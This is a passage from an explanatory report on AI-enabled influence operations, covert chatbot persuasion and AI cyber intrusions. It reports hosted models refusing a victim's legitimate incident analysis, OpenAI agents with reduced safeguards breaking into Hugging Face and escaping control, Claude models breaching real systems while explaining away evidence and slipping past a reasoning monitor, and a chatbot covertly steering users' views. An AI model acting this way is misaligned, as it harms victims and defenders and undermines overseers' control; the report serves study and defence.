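Real political movements coordinate too. A union might send its members a template and ask them all to post it at noon, which would trigger the detectors for identical text and timing. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cautions that not all coordination comes from manipulation. The union members are open about who they are, so a fair rule requires evidence of deception as well as coordination.

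Detectors that use only public posts can't supply that evidence. In *TeleTwin*, the meaning-based detector had to flag 16.6% of the honest channels, about 32 of 195, to catch eight of the ten channels in the quietest campaign, so four flags in five would be wrong. If the same ten channels were hidden among 10,000 honest ones, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,660, and only one flag in 200 would be correct.

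The mistakes also affected some political groups more than others. One detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. During the June 2025 war, another detector, which compares wording, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of the Palestinian and other Arab ones. The percentages are rough because there were so few Israeli channels, but they show that a platform could unintentionally change which side it punishes by choosing a different detector. Channels that relay the same news agencies are especially likely to look coordinated.

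A detector can also wrongly flag people who sincerely repeat a campaign's claims because it persuaded them. In the simulation, some of the ordinary channels that the detector wrongly flagged had picked up the story from the campaign, so removing them would punish the campaign's targets.

A high score can therefore justify investigating the accounts or pausing recommendations of their posts to strangers, but not banning them. Before removing accounts, investigators should look for private evidence of a common operator, such as shared devices or payments. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they have flagged an account and to have a process for correcting mistakes.

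Requiring real names would make deception harder, but it would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers and exclude the millions of people online who have no identity documents. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously. As with proofs of personhood, an operation could still pay real people to take part, and dissidents would have to trust the verifier not to help their government find them.

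### What AI labels do

Labels take the opposite approach by showing readers how content was made. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) found that such labels are poorly suited to much of the political use of AI. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants.

Many of the fact-checkers and officials expected deepfakes that would deceive voters about what a candidate had said or done, but they saw relatively few. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, with labels or a cartoonish style, because openly artificial content carried less legal and reputational risk. Much of this content praised a candidate instead of attacking one. Viewers already knew such videos were AI-made, so a detector that correctly identified them would give viewers no new information.

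In Taiwan, interviewees worried more about campaigns that make an opinion look more common than it is. AI helps these campaigns by turning one message into many versions that seem to come from different people. A thousand such comments supporting a policy deceive readers about how many people support it. Readers couldn't tell from an "AI-generated" label on each comment whether the comments came from one person or a thousand, since a thousand real supporters might also have used AI to translate or edit what they wrote.

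The interviews can't show how common each use was, and creators may have changed their methods since 2024 as realistic video has become easier to make. Daepp and colleagues don't dismiss deepfakes. A convincing fake recording released the night before an election could still do harm, and a quick, accurate label might reduce it.

Experiments suggest that labels affect trust more reliably than they affect persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants saw a label saying an AI wrote the message, others saw one crediting a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

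Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) did find an effect in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*. In experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK, the label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them. But it affected true headlines as well as false ones, and the effect was only a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. The two results are compatible, since a reader can doubt a news report because of its source and still find a policy argument convincing. Neither result gives platforms a good way to reduce belief in falsehoods without also reducing belief in true statements.

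A label that identifies the source can be more relevant. In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation*, Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross (2020) found that telling viewers about a channel's ties to the Russian state reduced the effect of its election misinformation, but only when the label was too prominent to miss. The label would still be accurate if the channel replaced its presenters with AI. However, the platform has to discover the tie first, and covert operations try to hide it.

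### A private conversation with one chatbot

Rules against coordination don't help when a single chatbot tries to persuade a single user, because no accounts are working together and no post spreads in public. An AI label doesn't help either, because the user already knows they are talking to an AI. How much this matters depends on how persuasive such conversations are and how often they happen.

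*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on the first question, with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. In a separate test with real money, it raised about three times as much for charity as the canvassers.

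The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

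For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

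| Experiment | Persuasion | When measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation with an AI | Immediately | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The same conversation | About 10 months later | 1.9 points |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of covert arguments | At the end | 1 percentage point in support |
| Velez and colleagues | One open conversation | Immediately | 21 percentage points in support |

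The covert effect of 1 point is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a more sensitive index of three questions, the chatbot had a small effect, about a tenth of the open conversation's.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject come up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Users whose conversations offered more openings for the subject saw more arguments but did not change their minds more.

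Timing probably explains part of the gap between covert and open persuasion. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many covert mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was nearly three times the overall one, though Velez and colleagues caution against interpreting that comparison causally. Even this larger effect was less than a third of the open conversation's. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up also shows persuasion fading, so the 21 points shouldn't be taken as a lasting change.

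Members of the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, which would make it easier to catch. The experiment tested a single, fairly obscure issue and used only instructions to existing models. A company that trained a model specifically to persuade might do better.

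Velez and colleagues propose independent audits of chatbots' replies, since even covert persuasion has to appear in what users read. If an auditor ran 100 test conversations like those in the experiment, there would be a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention of basic income. A mention alone proves little, so the auditor would have to compare the replies with earlier ones or with those of other chatbots.

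The test accounts would also need to express different opinions. The experimental chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so an auditor who averaged its replies might conclude it was balanced. A company could also try to recognize the auditor's accounts and treat them differently.

Companies can control changes to their chatbots' instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the instructions, and keeping a tamper-evident log of them, would make it harder for one employee to do this. These measures wouldn't stop a company whose leaders wanted the change, so outside audits are still necessary.

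Campaigns can also use chatbots to text voters who never chose to talk to one. A messaging service could cap how many strangers each sender may contact in a day. This would probably do more than limiting the length of replies, because an AI held to human speed was still as persuasive as a trained debater and could carry on thousands of conversations at once. If a campaign reached 1% of voters and shifted support among them by 21 percentage points, overall support would move by 0.21 points. That could decide a very close election if the conversations happened just before the vote.

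## Do standard security controls hold against AI intruders?

Anyone breaking into a company's computers has to log in, run a program or copy a file, and the computers can record or refuse each step. Security teams designed most of their controls to stop human criminals, but most of those controls also pass the swap test. A firewall, for example, applies the same rules to a connection whether a person or an AI is making it.

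It is harder to say whether the controls still work against the speed and volume of an AI agent's attacks. Some of the best public evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

### How the main controls work

Phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or a physical security key, protects people who fall for a fake website:

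1. When an employee registers, her device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that one site and gives the site the public key.
2. At each login, the site sends her browser a random number.
3. The browser adds the address of the site it is really visiting, and the device signs both with the private key.
4. The site accepts the login only if the signature is valid and the address is its own.

On a fake site, the browser supplies the fake site's address, so the criminal gets nothing that works on the real site, however persuasive the email was and whoever wrote it.

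A code sent by text message is weaker than a security key, because a criminal can persuade someone to type the code into a fake site. Kurt Thomas and Angelika Moscicki reported in Google's *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019) that text codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones, while security keys stopped all attacks of both kinds. The study is old, but it suggests that if AI let criminals make every bulk attack as effective as a targeted one, the share getting past text codes would rise from 4% to 24%, and security keys would still stop them all.

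Programs have credentials too. A company can limit what each credential permits, as with the shopper's $60 grocery assistant, and make it expire quickly. If a credential lasts an hour and a thief steals it at a random moment, it has 30 minutes left on average. A person might spend that time working out what it gives access to. On its busiest day, the Hugging Face intruder averaged one action every 11 seconds, which is about 160 in half an hour. Quick expiry protects much less against a fast intruder unless the credential also permits very little.

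Network separation divides a company's systems into sections and checks any connection between them, so an intruder who takes over a web server can't go straight to the payroll database. Companies can also restrict outbound connections, which intruders need for receiving commands and sending out stolen data. The easy way is to block addresses with bad reputations, but the Hugging Face intruder sent its traffic through ordinary public websites with good reputations. A stricter way is to allow only the addresses a server needs and block everything else, though someone has to update the list whenever the software changes.

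Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors, which leaves attackers fewer flaws to find. In older languages such as C, a mistake can let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, and an attacker may be able to exploit that to take control. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Rebert, 2024) reports that such flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its developers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages. But rewriting old software takes years, and other kinds of flaw remain. The intruder at Hugging Face exploited unsafe handling of datasets, which a memory-safe language would not have fixed.

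Alerts on unusual behavior are meant to catch intruders who get past the other controls. In advice on AI-powered threats summarized by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), Britain's data protection regulator recommends watching for strange login patterns, unexpected data transfers and abnormal use of the interfaces between programs, which would have been good advice before AI too.

One odd event rarely means much, so security software looks for several that involve the same credential or machine. Suppose that one credential in 100,000 is in a thief's hands on a given day, and that a login from a new location is 20 times as common for stolen credentials as for others. That login alone raises the probability of theft to about 0.02%, which isn't worth waking anyone for. If the same credential also reads secrets it has never used and sends data somewhere new, and each of these signs has the same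 likelihood ratio of 20, the three together give

odds = (1/99,999) × 20 × 20 × 20 ≈ 0.08

or a probability of about 7%. That justifies a phone call at night. The multiplication assumes that the signs are independent in legitimate use, though, and a newly installed AI assistant could set off all three on its first morning.

### What Hugging Face's defenders saw and did

Hugging Face (2026) recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, most of which failed. They ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Some took place on other systems before the intruder reached Hugging Face, where it spent roughly two and a half days.

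Hugging Face's monitoring software used a language model to sort security alerts, and a correlation among several of them revealed the compromise, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The security team then cut the intruder's network access, fixed the flaws it had used, rebuilt the affected servers and revoked the credentials it had taken.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
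|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | The earliest recovered action |
| Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 | About two-thirds of the recovered actions; the intruder gains administrator rights over several groups of servers |
| Monday 13 | The last recovered action, after the security team cuts network access |
| Thursday 16 | Hugging Face publicly attributes the intrusion to an AI agent system and says it doesn't know which model |
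| Monday 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and learns that it already has |
| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face knew that AI was involved before it knew whose AI it was. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. The log it analyzed runs to the afternoon of 13 July, so it must have finished its analysis between those dates, although its staff may have suspected an AI earlier.

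On 16 July the company still could not tell whether the model was a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one without safeguards. It also described a single "agent framework." An independent investigation published by Redwood Research in August found that roughly 1,200 agents were involved.

The containment didn't depend on identifying the model, because a stolen credential stops working when its owner revokes it. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found while investigating its own systems. OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident only when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives this sequence, based on OpenAI's presentation at a security conference.

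### What failed

The controls didn't keep the intruder out, and they were slow to stop it once it was in. Hugging Face called the weaknesses familiar and said a capable human could also have exploited them. They included overly broad access and credentials that lasted too long. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) singles out one shared credential that, because of a setup error, gave administrator rights over several groups of servers. With that credential, the intruder no longer needed a clever technique to move between the groups.

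Hugging Face said that correlating signals exposed the intrusion, but noze reports that the company lacked this correlation while the attack was running. The likely explanation, from Evron's *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, is that the systems raised alerts at the wrong level of urgency. The software could then have detected the intrusion without prompting anyone to act. Hugging Face's later fix fits this explanation. Two-thirds of the recorded activity took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

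The next problem came during the investigation. Hugging Face wanted AI to help it read the intruder's log, since 17,600 actions were too many to work through by hand. It first used leading hosted models. Forlini (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, and reports that they refused much of the work. The team had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

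Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about phishing emails applies here in reverse, since a model that receives attack code can't see the facts that make the request legitimate. In this case the safeguards delayed the victim, but they did nothing to slow the attacker, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals for a test.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It mattered for security because the intruder had disguised much of its traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets it had taken. If Hugging Face had revoked only those, the other three-quarters would still have worked. A company that can't analyze its logs quickly is safer replacing every credential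 the intruder might have reached.

Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, though it doesn't regard the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. An AI company could also approve known security teams in advance. But a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) argues in an article for SANS, a security training organization, that an exception process is no substitute for a model the team has already tested.

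The damage was modest. The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets of solutions to cybersecurity tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or software. This is weak evidence that the controls would have limited a thief, because the agents were looking for test answers. An employee who worked on the technical timeline told Forlini that the intruder always sent destructive commands to the cloud provider with a setting that only simulates the result. Someone with the same access and worse intentions could have deleted the data.

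### Attacks that ordinary practice would have stopped

Hugging Face faced unusually capable models with reduced safeguards, but most AI-assisted attacks appear to be easier to defend against. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

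This is the expert judgment of an agency that sees many incidents, but the NCSC can assess only attacks that somebody noticed, and the unnoticed ones may be more skillful. "Would have prevented" also applies only if the victims had followed good practice, and many hadn't.

Anthropic's experience supports the finding and the first of these reservations. In July it discovered that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models got in by basic means, such as weak passwords and services that required no login. Strong login requirements and routine checks for exposed services would have closed those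 routes to human intruders as well.

Two of the three organizations told Anthropic that they hadn't detected anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Speed alone can't explain why the two missed the intrusions. In a fuller assessment in September, which added a fourth incident, Anthropic (2026) put the active work in each run at between about 10 and 34 hours. An alert on unusual credential use would have had time to work if the organizations had set one up and somebody had been watching.

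That assessment also changed Anthropic's view of the models. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly. The difference matters a great deal to anyone training a model, but the organizations with weak passwords needed the same repairs either way.

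In one of the incidents, a model tried roughly 9,000 targets before finding one it could break into. A human intruder would have needed a lot of patience or a custom program to do the same. Small organizations have often been safe partly because nobody bothered to attack them, and they will lose that protection as searching for targets takes less effort.

### The objection from speed and scale

Critics of standard controls don't usually dispute the principles, but they argue that the controls assume human attackers who work slowly and give up, so that human defenders have time to respond. SC Media headed an opinion piece with the claim that human-speed defense has failed. Rescorla thinks AI's ability to find and exploit flaws currently favors attackers and may do so for some time.

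The speed part of the objection can be written as a race. Detection and response work only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to contain < time the intruder needs

At Hugging Face, the intruder went from its first foothold in a single program to administrator rights over several groups of servers in under 13 hours, by Willison's account. A person on call could plausibly have intervened in time if an urgent alert had arrived in the first few hours, but someone reading alerts on Monday morning would have been too late. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes a faster intrusion, observed by the security company Sysdig, in which an AI agent exploited a known flaw and copied an internal database within an hour. It would probably have copied the data before a person on call could wake up, log in and understand the alert.

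The obvious response is to contain intrusions automatically. Software can suspend a credential within seconds, but this sometimes interrupts legitimate work, so the company needs signals that are rarely wrong. One of the best is a decoy, such as a fake credential that the security team plants, that opens nothing, and that no employee has a reason to touch. If someone tries to use it, the software can safely cut off the machine the attempt came from without waiting for a person.

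AI intruders can also make many more attempts, which matters more for some barriers than others. If the attempts are independent, a barrier that fails one time in 1,000 has about a 2% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts, and over a 99% chance in 5,000. AI badly weakens the many controls that work mainly by making attacks tedious, such as running a service at an unusual address or having so many servers that a badly configured one is hard to find. But if the network doesn't permit a connection, trying it 5,000 times has the same result as trying it once. Real controls fall somewhere in between, since the network's own software may contain a flaw.

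The same arithmetic helps a defender who uses decoys. Suppose 1% of the credentials on a network are fake. An intruder who picks 10 at random has about a 10% chance of trying a fake one, but an agent that tests 300 has about a 95% chance. According to the SANS article, agents also can't easily tell decoys from real systems. Decoys didn't expose the Hugging Face intruder, so the case for them rests on this reasoning and on the judgment of the people who studied the incident. A cautious agent could also learn to try fewer things, which would make decoys less effective.

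Making many attempts also costs the attacker money. Evron reports an estimate that the AI processing for the Hugging Face attack cost $100,000. That is expensive for a petty criminal but not for a state. However, the price of running a model of any given ability has tended to fall quickly.

A large volume of attempts also hides an attack. Hugging Face found the successful path among thousands of failures, and each probe on its own looked too minor to escalate. The company concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Afterwards it still prioritized ordinary measures, such as narrow access, short-lived credentials and quicker correlation of alerts, but it now has less time to get them right and uses AI to help.

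### Patching against the clock

The objection is strongest for patching. A patch fixes a known flaw, but once it is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find that flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

Attackers were already exploiting flaws faster than organizations fixed them before AI agents became capable. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on a US government list of actively exploited flaws. Mass exploitation of flaws on the list typically showed up within five days. In a forecast to 2027, the NCSC considered it almost certain that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws, increasing attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

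The agents in the July incident did this at OpenAI too. Willison reports that they found a machine with a very recently disclosed Linux flaw, downloaded a public exploit for it and adapted it until it worked. OpenAI may have had little time to install the fix.

Patches also can't close flaws that nobody has reported. OpenAI fixed a previously unknown flaw in its internal software on 4 July, and by 19 July the agents had exploited another in the same product. Defenders are finding many flaws too, and curl's maintainers received dozens of findings at once from Anthropic's scanning program. If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, the number of known but unpatched flaws will grow for a while, even if every finder is honest. Over a longer period, defenders might gain more than attackers, because each fix removes a flaw for everyone who updates, and attackers then have to find new ones.

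The simplest response is to install every patch immediately, but a bad patch can do as much damage as an intruder. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its detection software and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. The update wasn't a patch, but it shows the risk of sending new code to every machine at the same time.

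*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence attributed a November outage at the National Security Agency to work done under pressure to patch AI-discovered flaws. Several large companies had outages in the same week, but neither they nor the government found evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

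A company can compare the two risks. Suppose that a break-in through an exposed server would cost $5 million, that an outage would cost $2 million, and that three days of testing would cut the chance of a disastrous patch from 2% to 0.2%. Testing then saves $36,000 on average. What it costs depends on how likely an attack is while the server waits:

| Daily chance of a break-in before patching | Expected cost of waiting three days | Better choice |
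|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $15,000 | Test first |
| 0.5% | $75,000 | Patch at once |

The numbers are invented, but they show how AI can change which policy is right even if no one knows whether a particular attacker uses it. The rule "Install patches after three days" passes the swap test, but it may be left over from a time when attackers needed weeks.

Companies can reduce both risks. A company can patch 1% of its machines, wait an hour for problems and then continue, with a quick way to restore the old version. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases like this after its outage. A company can also take a vulnerable server off the public internet while it tests the patch. Neither measure helps much with medical devices or factory equipment that the owner can't easily restart. Owners may have to keep that equipment on a separate network to make up for patches that come late or never.

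### Recognizing an AI intruder

Some security teams are trying to identify AI intruders by their behavior. Elastic (2026), a company that sells detection software, lists signs that Hugging Face's responders noticed. The intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes within seconds. It followed a skillful exploit with a malformed command and took inefficient routes that no person would choose. Its searches also contained text from the benchmark it was trying to solve.

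Elastic recommends using these signs as background when investigating an alert, and advises against blocking activity based on them alone. Its main alerts are triggered by what a program does, such as reading passwords it has no reason to read or contacting an unusual address. Elastic would keep those alerts on even for an approved AI assistant. This advice is sensible, but Elastic has a commercial interest in the alerts it recommends and tested its tools on a reconstruction of the attack with mock data.

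Blocking anything that acts like an AI would be a particular problem for a company like Hugging Face, whose customers run AI agents on its platform every day. Evron notes that these agents' legitimate activity resembles an attack. Repetition is also an unreliable sign of AI, since a human's badly written script may repeat itself and a more careful model might not. The benchmark text was peculiar to this incident, since a criminal's agent would have no benchmark to solve.

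Knowing the intruder was an AI was more useful after the break-in. Language models can invent things, and the responders had to sort through a log full of the agents' monologues and code that looked malicious but did nothing. The SANS article reports that they couldn't tell scattered benchmark code from real hidden malware, so they rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Someone who assumed the intruder was human might have spent weeks trying to work out what each file was for. But rebuilding from clean copies is also the safest course after a human has had administrator rights, so knowing an AI was involved mainly saved time.

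AI companies can look for attacks in their own models' activity, where they already know that a model is acting. Anthropic tested its monitoring on the records of its own incidents. The filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely, which happened during exercises for which it had switched such filters off. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident because it classified the target as simulated based on that reasoning. Like any provider's logs, these tools miss criminals who run open-weight models.

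They did reveal break-ins that the victims and their security controls had missed. But Anthropic's first review, which covered about 141,000 records, overlooked the fourth incident, which dated from January and came to light in August. The company then scanned 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. An organization that relied on the AI company to report an intrusion could have waited seven months to learn of it.

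## When is it worth knowing that AI was involved?

AI companies know without a detector that AI was involved, because every request they receive is a request to an AI. They can also read what the customer asks for. A bank sees one odd payment and a hacked company sees one intruder, but the provider of the attacker's model may see the plan, the tools and the other targets.

### What providers can see

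Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how a provider can warn a customer whose requests its filters keep blocking, temporarily reduce their access, or ban them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a further stage in which investigators study what the customer was doing, identify them if the evidence allows, and share their findings with governments and other companies. All of a provider's customers use AI, so using it is no evidence of crime. The provider has to judge what people do with the model, much as a bank judges payments.

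Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The sites looked independent and took different political sides, but they shared hosting, and Anthropic traced them all to one operator's account. In another, an attacker targeted about 30 AI companies in four days with similar techniques. Anthropic could see that the attempts were connected, although each company could see only the one on its own systems.

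It is harder to tell how much harm the bans prevented. Anthropic says it removed the French agency's account before the sites had built a real audience, but it also says most influence operations never find one. It can't track an operation's content outside Claude, so it relies on outside researchers to learn what happened next. Outsiders sometimes help uncover the operations too. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary company.

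A ban can also come too late. One group of data thieves went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Other attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use its account with an AI provider. The provider then sees what looks like the key owner's activity. An activist ran a month-long hacking campaign this way and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

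Attackers can replace banned accounts, as in any Sybil attack. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it says Alibaba used to train its own models on Claude's answers, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Criminals can also divide their work between AI providers. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for images and suggested replies, so no single provider saw the whole scam.

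Even a successful ban may remove only a small part of an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators of the Russian campaign that hired researchers in Latin America mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and OpenAI mostly didn't see them create campaign content with it. Banning their accounts therefore couldn't by itself shut down the research center.

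When people run a model on their own computers, its provider has no logs of its use and no accounts to ban. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Clifford cites an early study in which undoing the safety training of several Llama models cost under $200.

This gap makes providers' figures hard to interpret. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable ones it found and says they "aren't typical misuse," so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. If it bans fewer attackers next year, there may be fewer attackers, or they may have moved to open models. Some users already switch models to avoid safeguards. Anthropic reports that employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model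 and a competitor's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. A ban is therefore most valuable when the hosted model can do something harmful that no open model can do yet.

### Checking users before granting access

A provider can also check who its customers are before they do anything wrong. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the text of a request often can't show whether it is dangerous. A vaccine researcher might ask which parts of a virus's surface human antibodies recognize. Someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect might ask the same thing, as one of several innocent-looking questions whose answers together reveal what the model would refuse to say directly. Going by the text alone, the model can't help the researcher without also helping the attacker.

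Wybitul's solution is to rely on facts about the user that are harder to fake than a story in the prompt:

1. The provider lists risky subjects, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each requires.
2. While the model writes an answer, a classifier checks whether the answer falls under one of those subjects.
3. If it does, the system looks up whether the user has the right credential.
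4. A verified user gets the answer, and the system logs it for audits. An unverified user gets a refusal that explains how to qualify.

Most requests would need no verification, and the model would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone. For risky subjects, Wybitul suggests that users confirm an institutional email address and have an authorized person at the institution vouch for them.

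Anthropic already does something similar for cybersecurity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the company's most capable models block activities such as ransomware development, and that it uses a Cyber Verification Program for work that both attackers and defenders do. In July, hosted models refused requests from Hugging Face's security team. Teams like this could benefit from getting verified before an emergency.

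Wybitul concedes that verification reduces users' privacy, gives them unequal access and will sometimes block harmless requests. A volunteer who maintains free software may have no institution to vouch for them. Verified accounts also become worth stealing, and Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through trusted-access programs. An institutional email address also proves little about intent. Two members of an espionage group that Anthropic banned were computing students at a Chinese university.

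Verification establishes who is responsible for a request, which is useful if something goes wrong, but it can't stop people from using an open model instead. It is easiest to justify for the few capabilities that could cause severe harm and that open models don't yet offer.

### Investigation and forecasting

An investigator who learns that an attacker used a hosted model has a new source of evidence, since the provider's records may identify other victims or show who was giving the orders. AI-made content can also be a lead. In 2026, OpenAI began one investigation with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much larger Russian campaign that included a supposed expert institute in Israel, a website of copied academic work, and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favored Russia.

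Knowing how an attacker uses AI can also change the response. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Blocking a malicious file might delay a human programmer for days but could delay this group much less. Defenders who know this can spend less effort on blocking individual files and more on revoking stolen credentials and watching for unusual behavior.

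A security team could also assume that every intruder works this quickly, and it would then lose little by not knowing whether AI was involved. Even if it doesn't assume this, it shouldn't delay containment to find out. KQED reports that Hugging Face shut out its intruder days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models.

Governments have more time when they decide which threats to prepare for, and they can tolerate mistakes about individual cases if the overall picture is right. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on how much AI helped the attacker and how much harm could result. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

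Attackers' requests for help with phishing fell by about 9%, while their requests for help finding accounts inside a network rose by a similar percentage. A government might reasonably conclude that organizations need better protection against intruders who have already got in. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, so agencies that concentrate on the most skilled groups could miss dangerous ones.

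The sample limits these conclusions, though. Guru and colleagues chose accounts they had enough detail about, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk. The accounts all come from one company, so the trend could be different among criminals who use open models.

### Holding a developer responsible

If an AI agent causes harm, a court may need to know whose agent it was before it can hold anyone responsible. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance (roughly, activity that unreasonably harms or endangers the community).

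According to the complaint, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, after deliberately removing safeguards it puts in its public models. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

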